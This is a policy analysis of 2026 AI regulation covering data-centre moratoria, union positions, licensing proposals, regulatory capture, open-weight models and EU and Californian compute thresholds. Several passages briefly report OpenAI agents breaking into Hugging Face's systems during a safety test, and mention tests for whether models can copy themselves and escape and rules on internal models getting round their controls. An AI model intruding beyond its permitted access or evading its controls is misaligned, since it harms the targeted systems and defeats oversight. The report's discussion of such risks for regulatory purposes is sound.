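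The law also weakens court challenges to projects. The law firm Orrick notes that the law limits federal courts' power to halt projects, even when those projects violate certain laws. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, warned that the time allowed to sue would fall from five years to 150 days, according to Inquisitr's *House votes 213-210 to advance Trump-backed energy permitting bill* (2026). Senator Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada, who voted against the bill, said its changes to historic-preservation law threatened Tribal sovereignty.

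However, a town can still refuse to rezone farmland for a data centre, because federal authority over transmission lines does not override the town's power over land. AI Now's objection therefore applies more clearly to state control of power lines and to lawsuits than to the local moratoria AI Now campaigns for. Kircher and Cha, two academics, look beyond the transmission rules and argue that the law removes chances for the public to comment on where data centres go and gives the executive branch new ways to exempt data centres from environmental rules.

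The "bailout" charge is harder to judge, because the law makes data centres pay more for the grid. *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* (Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that utilities could collect $55 billion in transmission costs from data centres, $35 billion more than under the old policy. Senator Martin Heinrich's office, which used the estimate to promote the bill, gave the period as a decade. Over ten years, the extra charge would average $3.5 billion a year, about half of what companies spent on building data centres in July 2026 alone. That is a substantial sum for other customers, but it is unlikely to deter a developer who gets connected to the grid sooner in return.

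Kircher and Cha also point out that transmission makes up only 15% of a retail electricity bill, and that for the rest the law relies mostly on voluntary steps by states. They fear that higher charges will push developers to burn gas on site. Evergreen Action expects the opposite. Developers already turn to gas when they cannot get a grid connection, and faster approval of power lines would give them an alternative. The outcome probably depends on whether new lines are ready before developers give up waiting for a connection and burn gas instead.

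### Why unions disagree

CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law and why it's* (2026) reports that unions and the clean-energy industry supported the law, while environmental and tribal groups opposed it. AI Now usually campaigns for workers, but in this case it opposed a law that unions supported.

The construction unions that oppose moratoria have a lot of work to protect, as Mills Rodrigo (2026) shows in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*. Companies spent more than $133 billion on data-centre construction over two years. In July they spent a record $6.5 billion, which accounted for all of that month's growth in non-residential construction. Excluding data centres, private non-residential construction spending in June was nearly 8% lower than a year earlier. In Northern Virginia, the work has allowed Local 26 of the International Brotherhood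 of Electrical Workers to take on hundreds of apprentices. In April North America's Building Trades Unions, a coalition of 14 unions, announced a labour agreement for building OpenAI and Oracle's campus in Michigan.

Spending figures do not measure how many people the work employs or for how long. Kircher and Cha, citing research on Texas, say that data centres create few permanent jobs. That weakens a developer's case to a town council, but it matters less to electricians, who move to the next site when a building is finished and so are at risk if no more sites are built.

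Tyler Turner, president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union (OPEIU), wants labour to unite against building data centres because of the technology they make possible. He was replying to Don Slaiman of Local 26, who had argued in August that people who want to keep streaming films and talking to chatbots should support data centres. Those who share Turner's concern can cite Amodei's warning that AI could push unemployment up to 20%, and the tens of thousands of layoffs that employers have already blamed on AI. Amodei's figure is a forecast, and employers may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, but office workers still have good reason to take the threat seriously before anyone can measure it precisely.

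A moratorium would affect the two unions' members differently. Electricians would almost certainly lose work soon, whereas the benefit to office workers would be uncertain, because employers could keep using the models they already have. Sanders tried to win over the building trades by requiring union labour on any data centre built after the moratorium. But that would do little for an apprentice who needs work this year, because those data centres may never be built.

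The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) has no members on either side of this dispute over construction jobs. Its president, Randi Weingarten, appeared at the event where Sanders unveiled moratorium legislation, but said over the summer that the union does not support a national moratorium. The AFT has also partnered with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers in AI. According to Mills Rodrigo, top labour leaders have been reluctant to side with the public against data centres because their own unions disagree.

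### Which training runs a construction halt would delay

Existing data centres could still train large models if construction stopped. By a rough calculation, a 20-megawatt site could perform the 2 × 10^25 operations estimated for GPT-4's training in about 41 days. An Nvidia H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so the site could run about 14,000 of them. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the site would perform about 5.7 × 10^18 a second. Many existing data centres are larger, and their owners could carry on with training runs that MIRI's draft treaty or the Sanders-Casar pause would forbid.

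A moratorium would delay training runs that are too large for any finished data centre. It would also make companies choose between using their chips to train new models and to serve customers. Both effects would grow with time, particularly if companies could not replace old chips. But for the first year, a company could probably train its next model almost on schedule by giving customers less computing power, and better training methods would let it do more with the same data centres.

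A halt to construction would be easier to enforce than a limit on training, because a company can hide what it is training more easily than it can hide a building site the size of several football fields. But inspectors under the moratorium bill would check construction, energy, water and jobs, while people who fear a particular kind of model would want them to check what the chips are doing.

The bill's requirement for federal approval of AI products could do more for existential-risk advocates than the delay. However, officials would review a product only before its release, so a company could train a dangerous model and use it internally for AI research without submitting it.

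### Whether the work would move abroad

A developer that cannot build in New York can build in another state, so state and local moratoria may barely affect the total amount of computing power. Under a national moratorium, it would have to build abroad. Sanders anticipated this, and his bill would ban exports of chips and computers for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. Read strictly, the bill requires those laws to cover product approval, job displacement and the sharing of AI's wealth, so the ban would apply to nearly every country, including US allies.

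The ban on hardware transfers would make relocation much harder as long as the best chips depend on American companies. It would not stop American developers from renting computing power in existing overseas data centres, or Chinese companies from building with Chinese chips. The sponsors said the bill would end a global race to build an AI "that destroys the planet", but without an agreement with China it could only slow some of the competitors.

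### Agreement on a measure and agreement on its purpose

ControlAI does not support data-centre moratoria because it considers them irrelevant. Although Sanders cites FLI's pause letter in his bill, the letter's signers did not ask anyone to stop building data centres. FLI's later call to regulate access to computing power came closer to that demand, but a country could control who uses computing power, and for what, while still building more data centres.

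The AI Now Institute campaigns for the moratoria but rejects the reason Sanders put first. In November, the institute wrote that its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, distinguishes real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims". The AFT holds nearly the opposite combination of views, since it endorsed the prohibition on superintelligence in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*.

If a developer offered a town a data centre with its own clean power, no effect on bills or water, and union labour throughout, many residents who voted against data centres in November might accept, and the electricians certainly would. Turner would still object, because the data centre would run software that could replace his members. Someone who fears extinction from AI would want to know what the company intended to train there, as they would with a data centre in any other town.

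## Licences and government approval before release

Licensing makes an activity illegal without an authority's prior approval, as with running a bank or selling a new drug. Unlike a halt, it lets approved companies proceed. Existential-risk advocates and union leaders have both asked for AI licences, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI in 2023. Altman's support is one reason many labour and human-rights critics suspect that licences would serve the largest companies.

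### Four permissions that people call licensing

Permission to be a developer applies to a company, whatever it builds. A bank needs this kind of licence before it takes its first deposit, and the charter in the Sanders-Casar bill would work similarly. Permission to train a model applies to a single project and is given before the model exists. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) compares it to the special certificate that an experimental aircraft needs in the United States before anyone may test it.

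Certification and permission to sell both concern a finished model. An examiner, who may work for a private firm, certifies a model by confirming that it meets a written standard. A government gives permission to sell the model in its market and can later withdraw that permission. A law can combine the two by making a private certificate a condition of sale.

A rule about release, like the product reviews in Sanders's data-centre bill, does not cover what happens earlier. Anderljung and colleagues point out that someone may steal or leak a model before release, and that companies try new models out on hired testers. A company might also never release a model, and sell only what the model invents. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a safety test, so a rule about release would not have covered them.

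A licence also differs from weaker rules because the company has to wait if the regulator does nothing. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a framework under which developers would have to submit each new frontier model to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore be effective only if CAISI had the staff and tools to review every frontier model in time. A licensing authority with too few staff would instead delay safe models along with dangerous ones.

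### Proposals from advocates, companies and Congress

In its April 2023 policy brief, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked for developers to need something close to permission to train AI systems, and certification from accredited private auditors before deploying them. The certification requirement would cover general-purpose models, models trained with large amounts of computing power, and systems likely to affect people's rights or wellbeing. FLI took the idea from the European Union's planned "conformity assessments", which high-risk AI systems would have to pass before deployment. It contrasted these with the voluntary American framework, which let an organisation "accept" the risks it created for everyone else.

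FLI also wanted governments to make access to large amounts of specialised computing power conditional on a comprehensive risk assessment. Suppliers of chips and cloud computing would have to check who their customers were, and chips would carry software that could alert regulators to unauthorised training runs. Read literally, though, the proposal only required a developer to complete the assessment and include a plan for reducing the risks. FLI did not say that an official had to approve the assessment, and without approval the rule would be closer to a filing requirement than a licence.

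Altman proposed a broader licensing scheme to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. Applicants would have to pass tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto other computers, and undergo audits by independent experts. An "effort" could be a company, a training run or a product, so his proposal does not fit neatly under any one of the four permissions.

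Anderljung and colleagues, some of them staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, worked out the idea in more detail that July. They proposed a licence for wide release and suggested adding one for development. To get and keep the release licence, a company would have to show that it met safety standards. The standards they sketched would require the company to test the model for dangerous capabilities, test whether people can control it, let outside experts examine it, and watch for new risks after release. If a model posed severe risks that nobody could reduce with enough confidence, the company would have to keep it off the market and consider deleting it.

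A development licence might require a company to protect its models from theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each new training run. Anderljung and colleagues cited the American rules on dangerous pathogens, under which laboratories must register with the government and accept inspections. They thought licences were justified only for the riskiest AI, and warned that requiring them for the systems of 2023 could be excessive. They first wanted evidence that AI could cause large-scale harm. That case is much easier to make now that AI agents have broken into another company's systems.

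In 2024, four US senators proposed federal oversight of the hardware, development and deployment of frontier models. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Jack Reed's office, called it the first congressional framework to deal exclusively with extreme risks. Later that year, a bipartisan bill proposed an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to test frontier models before deployment (MacKenzie, *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*). Neither proposal became law.

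Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, went further with the MONITOR Act, which he introduced on 3 December 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Three months earlier, Schiff (2026) had written in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that he had been hearing about "the existential threat to humankind for years". He feared that Congress would let AI companies regulate themselves, as it had done with social media.

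The MONITOR Act would make it illegal to release an advanced model without approval. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls it a "full-on licensing regime" and compares it with Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Under the SAFE AI Act, models would have to meet government standards, and government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use and before release. The Commerce Secretary could block models that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months.

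### The critics' own versions

The AI Now Institute took drug regulation as its example, partly because it puts the burden of proof on companies. In *Zero Trust AI Governance* (2023), written with two other advocacy groups, the institute argued that companies should have to prove at every stage of a system's life that it is not harmful. Otherwise the people harmed have to discover the problem, find its cause and persuade an official to act.

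AI Now's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) examines the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether a drug may be sold in the United States. Drug companies run expensive trials because they cannot sell without the results, so the FDA's control of the market also produces knowledge that would not otherwise exist. The FDA also requires evidence that a drug works. Safety tests for frontier models have no such requirement, so a harmless model that does its job badly could pass all of them.

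The Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU), the country's main union federation, wants licences for AI models. Its secretary, Donnelly (2026), set out the proposal in September in *AI tech pioneers' fears of AI beyond human control*. Developers would submit their products to regular safety audits, build guardrails against high-risk uses, govern themselves properly and report major incidents. Australia's new Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute would run the system with greater powers. A company that broke the rules would face heavy penalties, and the government could ultimately ban its models from the Australian market if they caused harm by operating unsafely.

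Donnelly drew on both groups' concerns. She cited the Hugging Face attack and the AI researchers who had resigned over the fate of humanity, but added that nobody needs to believe "the most cataclysmic future scenarios" to see serious risks now. She also listed harms workers already suffer, including harassment, deepfakes, intrusive surveillance and the theft of their creative and academic work. However, the licence conditions she described would not require developers to pay for that work or ask permission to use it.

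### What an applicant would have to prove

| Proposal | Permission | What the applicant would have to show | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI, April 2023 | Certification before deployment | It has reduced the risks, disclosed those that remain and has protocols for limiting harm | Accredited private auditors |
| FLI, April 2023 | Close to permission to train | A completed risk assessment with a plan for reducing harm | Not specified |
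| Altman, May 2023 | Any large "effort" | The model passes tests for dangerous capabilities | A new agency and independent experts |
| Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | Permission to train | Protection against theft, an incident register and a risk assessment before each run | A government authority |
| Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | Permission to release | Compliance with safety standards | A government authority, with outside experts |
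| AI Now, 2023 and 2024 | Drug-style permission to sell | The system is not harmful and works as claimed | A public regulator |
| ACTU, September 2026 | Permission to sell in Australia | Steps to reduce serious risks, with regular audits and incident reports | A stronger AI Safety Institute |
| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Permission to release | The model is not too dangerous to release | Independent verification organisations, under a federal regulator |

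These tests differ most in how they treat uncertainty. A developer can never quite show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because the testers may not have found the instructions that would bring it out. Anderljung and colleagues would let a company release a model when tests had found no severe risk but left notable uncertainty. The company would have to monitor the model closely and might have to limit who received its parameters. After perhaps 12 months without clear evidence of severe risk, the model could count as safe. Under AI Now's principle, the same model would stay off the market until its developer had resolved the uncertainty.

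The two approaches would also catch different products. A safety test that checks whether a frontier model can design a pathogen would not flag the software that marked down the job applicant for caring for her father. A regulator applying AI Now's test could ask that software's vendor for evidence that its scores predict job performance and do not penalise carers. But a model that can design a pathogen might pass AI Now's test, because it might work exactly as its maker claims. A regulator who wanted to catch both products would therefore need both tests.

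A requirement to prove effectiveness is hardest to apply to general-purpose models. A drug company tests a fixed dose on patients with a particular disease, but a chatbot's users may want a translation, a diagnosis or a eulogy. If the developer claims only that the chatbot is a useful assistant, it has very little to prove. A regulator could instead require evidence from whoever sells the model for a particular job, such as ranking applicants, but it would then have to review thousands of products instead of a few models.

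Unlike a pill, a model may also change many times a year. FLI noted that the EU's draft law would require a new assessment after any substantial modification. Anderljung and colleagues wanted outside experts to be able to check proposed changes quickly, before the developer made them. Without such an arrangement, licensing would either delay minor fixes or leave a licence covering a version that the developer has since changed.

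### The regulatory-capture argument

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator or a rule comes to serve the companies it should restrain. Timnit Gebru alleged regulatory capture in an interview on 1 October 2026, two days after President Trump and the heads of the leading AI companies signed voluntary safety standards. In the interview, introduced by Goodman (2026) in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, Gebru said that technology leaders market their systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" instead of discussing how unreliable they are. According to Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she added that the companies lobby for "self-policing and self-regulation" so that nobody will hold them "liable through existing laws".

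Opponents of licensing make an argument similar to Gebru's, although she was attacking voluntary rules and a licence is compulsory. Their argument has three premises: a licence costs small companies proportionately more than large ones; the large companies have most of the expertise, so they end up writing the standards; and government approval of a product replaces liability and other law. If all three are true, a licence would protect the leading companies from competitors and courts while the public believed that the government was restraining them.

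A licence that applies to everyone would cost small companies a larger share of their revenue than large ones. A $5 million audit would take 10% of the annual revenue of a company that brings in $50 million, but only 0.05% for one that brings in $10 billion. Legislators have usually responded by exempting small developers. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill from June 2026, covers only frontier developers with more than $50 million in annual revenue. One supporter of the later FRONTIER Act, quoted by Capitol Releases, said the bill would apply to just a "handful" of companies.

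An exemption protects a start-up or a university laboratory, but it does much less for a company that is about to challenge the leaders. Training a competitive model takes so much money and computing power that the company will usually lose the exemption at about that point. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that governments could subsidise smaller organisations' compliance costs. Still, the audit is a minor obstacle compared with the cost of the chips, which already keeps nearly everyone out, so a licence would probably raise the barrier only slightly.

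The premise about who writes the standards is harder to answer. Anderljung and colleagues themselves warned that regulators with too little expertise depend on the companies for information, which makes capture more likely. They recommended involving many interest groups in writing the rules, relying on independent experts, rotating officials between posts, and making former regulators wait before joining a company they had supervised. Some of them worked for AI companies, which illustrates the difficulty, since much of the relevant knowledge was inside the companies in 2023.

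Both groups have since asked the government to take over this task. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a letter to the Senate demanding mandatory independent audits and binding safety standards set by "the government, not AI companies". FLI and the Center for AI Safety's campaigning arm signed it, as did Public Citizen, Common Cause and Consumer Reports, none of which campaigns mainly about extinction. The signatories accept the critics' point about companies and call for stronger public control in response.

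It is hard to keep evaluators independent. If a developer chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. Credit-rating agencies had the same incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that issued securities paid for the ratings. The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills rely on independent verification organisations, whose independence would depend largely on who selects and pays them. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. The SAFE AI Act would use government evaluators instead, but officials who spend years inside a company may come to share its outlook or hope for a job there.

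The remaining premise is that a licence replaces other law. Whether it does depends on how legislators write the licensing law. Drivers need a licence and can still be sued for causing a crash, but a licensing law can also shield companies from other rules. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. None of the three bills from December would override stronger state laws, and the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. A legislator can therefore support licensing without accepting the bargain that worries Gebru.

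### What companies and unions have lobbied for

If licences served the leading companies, those companies should be asking for them. Altman asked a Senate committee for licensing in 2023, but in May 2025 he told another that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". By December 2026 he was again calling for standards to keep people in control of AI, a vaguer demand than licensing.

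Anthropic has asked for lighter rules than a licence. In 2025 Amodei wanted Congress to make developers disclose how they test powerful models and publish their plans for reducing risk before release, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported. A year later Politico published a draft bill the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent and could forestall stronger regulation later.

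This record counts against the idea that the companies want strict licences to keep rivals out. It fits Gebru's version much better, because a company facing growing demands for regulation gains from a mild federal law that takes the place of a strict one. Schiff wrote in September that he was glad the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation", but whether he should be glad depends on which regulation they support once a bill is in front of them.

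President Trump's practice shows how approval can go wrong without a statute. Roll Call reported that he set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models by executive order in mid-2026. Donnelly argued in September that Trump had since become a de facto regulator, deciding which models companies may release with only America's interest in mind. Hashim and colleagues likewise write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. An informal approver can favour a company whose leaders please him, and a rejected company has no published standard to cite in an appeal. A licensing law with written criteria would make such favouritism easier to challenge.

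The ACTU's support is further evidence that companies are not alone in wanting licences. Australian unions would gain nothing from keeping competitors away from OpenAI, and Donnelly complained that big business opposed effective regulation and wanted Australia to "let it rip". But sincere supporters can still help people with other motives. The economist Bruce Yandle illustrated this in 1983 with Sunday closing laws for alcohol, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers because they could sell more. The ACTU would therefore need to follow the drafting closely after a government had adopted its proposal, checking, for instance, whether union members could help write the audit standards and whether the safety institute could exclude a company with political allies in Washington.

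### What licences would mean for open-weight models

Licensing usually depends on the authority being able to withdraw permission later. If a chatbot runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can comply by switching it off. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. Once thousands of people have downloaded the weights, neither the developer nor the government can recall the copies, so the decision made before release is almost the only one that has any effect.

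Many of the safeguards that make a risky model acceptable also fail once the weights are public. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that a company whose model had both safe and severely dangerous uses could check its customers' identities, restrict further training of the model, prohibit some applications and monitor use. A developer can't reliably do any of this when other people run the model on their own computers. A licence that required these safeguards would effectively ban open release for models in that category, even if the law never mentioned open weights.

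An early case shows how quickly others can build on published weights. In March 2023, about three months after ChatGPT's release, Stanford researchers took Meta's LLaMA model and trained it further on answers from an OpenAI system. The result, Alpaca, imitated ChatGPT and cost less than $600 to make. The researchers took it offline because of concerns about cost and safety, but left instructions online for reproducing it. Alpaca did not match the abilities of OpenAI's larger model, so the case is better evidence that modifying a model is cheap than that anyone can copy a frontier model for $600.

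Some supporters of licensing want to restrict open release for this reason. Jason Matheny, then head of the research organisation RAND, argued in 2023 that the government should be able to say that sufficiently capable tools "can't be freely shared around the world". But one country's licensing rules do not bind developers elsewhere. Australia could ban a company from selling access to a model, but Australians could still download open weights published in China unless the government also blocked the download or banned possession.

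Open releases abroad would also weaken an American licensing test. Anderljung and colleagues would count a capability as dangerous only if access to the model significantly increased the risk compared with what people could already do without it. Once a foreign developer has published the weights of a model with that capability, an American applicant can argue that its own model adds little risk. If the regulator accepted that argument, it would have to relax its standard whenever a less cautious country allowed a release, but rejecting it would keep American companies from selling something that people could already download.

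People who worry about corporate power have reasons to defend open AI models. The *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which Mozilla organised in October 2023, accepted that open models carry risks but argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. It also warned that hastily adopting the wrong regulation could concentrate power. A hospital that runs an open model on its own machines does not have to send patients' records to an AI company, and a small firm that runs one is protected from a supplier's sudden price rises. Researchers can study an open model without asking the developer, who might refuse if the findings were likely to be embarrassing.

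Others doubt that publishing weights takes much power away from the largest companies. David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West (who helps lead AI Now) and Meredith Whittaker argued in *Open (For Business)* (2023) that a few companies still control the computing power, data and labour needed to build large models. They added that a company can even profit from openness, because outside developers improve its tools for free and build products that fit its systems. The companies also use the language of openness to argue for exemptions from regulation.

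The two sides are partly describing different kinds of power. Published weights give more people the power to use, inspect and adapt an existing model. A union's research office, for example, could download one and test whether it marks down job applicants who took time off to care for a relative. But the office could not train the next frontier model, and if the developer stopped publishing weights, the office would have to keep using the old model.

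Labour and human-rights critics who defend openness therefore disagree with existential-risk advocates about the most capable models, but they need not disagree about weaker ones. Anderljung and colleagues would impose no extra restrictions on a model that is extremely unlikely to pose severe risks even after others improve it, so its developer could publish the weights. For a model that could help someone make a pathogen, the critics would have to show that wider scrutiny and less dependence on large companies justify a release that nobody can undo.

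## Regulating models by size or by use

Legislators who want to restrict only the most capable AI models have mostly identified them by size, measured by training compute. A use-based rule applies to what a system does, such as ranking job applicants or scoring borrowers, whatever its size. Existential-risk advocates tend to favour size-based rules because they fear the harm a powerful model could do, whoever buys it. Labour and human-rights critics usually care more about uses, because a faulty score harms a job applicant just as much when the software is small. Even so, when the European Union (EU) first proposed a purely use-based law, both groups opposed it.

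### How to estimate training compute

Engineers count training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For many large language models, this formula gives a good approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P the number of parameters, and D the number of tokens (words or parts of words) the model processes in training. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. Predicting the token takes about two, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

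Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 3.6 × 10^25, operations. That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but below the 10^26 used in American state laws. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 8.4 × 10^22 operations, roughly 430 times fewer, which is below both thresholds.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula and an alternative based on hardware. Under the alternative, a developer multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their top speed and the share of that speed they reach. In one example, 200,000 chip-hours at 3 × 10^14 operations a second and 50% utilisation come to about 10^23 operations. The Commission wants the estimate to be accurate to within 30% with either method.

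Deciding what to count is harder. If a developer generates 100 pieces of private training text and keeps the best ten, the Commission counts the computing used to generate all 100. But it does not count the computing used in failed experiments. It also leaves out the training of a larger "parent" model that a smaller one learns to imitate, a technique called distillation. A distilled model can therefore gain some of its parent's abilities without adding the computing used to train the parent to its own total.

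### The dispute over general-purpose models in Europe

The European Commission's original April 2021 proposal for the AI Act applied most of its requirements to AI with high-risk uses. A general-purpose model has no single use, so its developer would have faced almost none of these requirements. A company that adapted the model to screen job applicants would have had to meet them instead.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) objected in *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), a year before its pause letter. It wanted developers of general-purpose systems to assess foreseeable misuse and pass an outside assessment before selling them. The submission does not mention extinction. Its examples were anti-Muslim bias, leaks of personal data, and a chatbot built on GPT-3 that had told a person to commit suicide. FLI also argued that small European firms could not fix faults in a model made by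 a large American company, and that one fault could spread to hundreds of products.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, then proposed some duties for these developers. A developer would be exempt if its instructions excluded all high-risk uses, unless it had sufficient reason to expect misuse.

AI Now and DAIR attacked this exemption in April 2023, weeks after Gebru had criticised FLI's pause letter. Gebru helped lead the work on *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”* (2023), which had more than 50 signatories, according to the AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act*. *Five considerations* argues that developers choose the training data and the design, while a firm that adapts the model for résumé screening usually cannot inspect either, so a disclaimer would leave that firm responsible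 for faults it could not find. It compares such disclaimers to online privacy notices, which rarely tell people how companies use their data.

In *FLI Position Paper*, three months later, Brakel and Uuk (2023) asked legislators to delete the same exemption. They wanted the law to cover general-purpose systems "regardless of whether they are later used in a high-risk use case". Like AI Now, they mentioned discrimination and the burden on smaller firms. But they also feared that these systems could make chemical, biological and cyber weapons cheap to develop, and they wanted the law to cover future systems that act and plan over long periods.

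The two groups differed on what developers should have to do. FLI wanted auditors to run models through a range of standard tests. AI Now and its co-authors warned that no settled tests covered the full range of harms, so testing could become a formality. They wanted civil society to help set the requirements. FLI also wanted developers to monitor how business customers used their models and cut off those who created risks. That could prevent some misuse, but it would give the largest AI companies more control over the firms that depend on them.

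### The structure that became law

The AI Act, which took effect in stages from August 2024, combines both approaches. One part bans some uses and imposes duties on others that it classifies as high-risk, including certain uses in hiring. The other part applies to developers of general-purpose models, regardless of how customers use the models.

All these developers have duties on copyright and training data, and most must also document their models and give information to firms that build on them. A stricter tier covers models with "systemic risk", whose developers must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in this tier, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed that threshold. The developer can argue that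 the model is not among the most advanced, but the Commission will not exempt it just because it has safeguards. The Commission can also put a model below the threshold in the tier if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

Both groups therefore got duties that a developer cannot avoid with a disclaimer about high-risk uses. But FLI did not get compulsory outside assessment before sale. It had also opposed a different division of general-purpose systems into classes, because companies might arrange their business to fall into the less regulated class.

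AI Now and its co-authors had wanted a broader definition of general-purpose AI that included ordinary statistical models for tasks such as allocating welfare benefits. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose only if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can either generate language or turn text into images or video. Most of those statistical models would not qualify, although the rules on uses may still cover them.

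The two parts now apply on very different schedules.

| Part of the AI Act | Date |
|---|---|
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Commission can enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models sold before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk uses, including in hiring | 2 December 2027, moved from 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk AI inside products already under EU safety laws | 2 August 2028 |

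An amending law that took effect in July 2026 set the later dates for high-risk uses (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Legislators wanted the standards and guidance to be ready first, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

Meanwhile, the Commission has started to use its powers over models. It can inspect them, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The EU can already enforce its rules on the largest models,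 but its rules on hiring software won't protect job applicants for another year.

### A large model in the laboratory and a small one in the hiring office

Suppose a developer keeps the 400-billion-parameter model for its own staff, who use it to write code for the next model. The model is above the EU threshold, but the AI Act may not apply to a model that nobody outside the company can use. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, calls this an open question and sets out the arguments on each side.

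According to the law's preamble, a model counts as being on the market once the developer builds it into one of its own systems and puts that system into service. A coding agent for the developer's staff could meet this description. But the law exempts AI that a developer builds and uses only for scientific research, as well as research done before a system goes into service. Pistillo thinks the scientific research exemption is narrow and does not cover work aimed at a product.

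The Commission's guidelines count internal use if it is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. A laboratory in San Francisco could argue that its coding agent meets neither condition, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) covers internal use directly. It requires the largest developers to assess the risk that a model used internally will get round the controls on it, and to send the state a summary of their assessments, normally every three months. The public cannot see these summaries. The law applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so this model is too small to be covered. It could therefore escape both the European and the Californian rules, though a model trained with three times as much compute would be subject to California's.

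The gap matters because companies often use models well before they sell them. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release. A list of high-risk uses would close the gap only if it included AI research, and the EU's list does not include it.

Suppose a recruitment firm uses the 7-billion-parameter model to reject the applicant who spent two years caring for her father. None of the compute thresholds applies, and California's law would not protect her even if the model were larger, because it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. New York's definition is identical, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). Thousands of unfair rejections would not count under either law. The EU's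 definition of systemic risk is broader and includes harm to fundamental rights, so a very large model might qualify if many employers used it and it discriminated against applicants.

| Rule | Large model used only by its developer | Small model that rejects applicants |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties above 10^25 operations | Large enough, but unclear whether internal use counts | Not covered |
| California's law, above 10^26 | Not covered at 3.6 × 10^25 | Not covered |
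| EU duties for high-risk uses | Not covered when used for AI research | Covered from December 2027 |
| Sanders-Casar pause, if enacted | Covered | Not covered |

### Objections to compute thresholds

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that a fixed compute threshold becomes less reliable as developers improve their data and model designs. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four ways to build a frontier-level model while staying under a threshold: training a smaller existing model further, reusing parts of other models, enlarging an existing model, or letting the finished model compute for much longer before it answers. Every existing rule with a compute threshold counts the computing used in training, and none attaches duties to the computing used to run the model.

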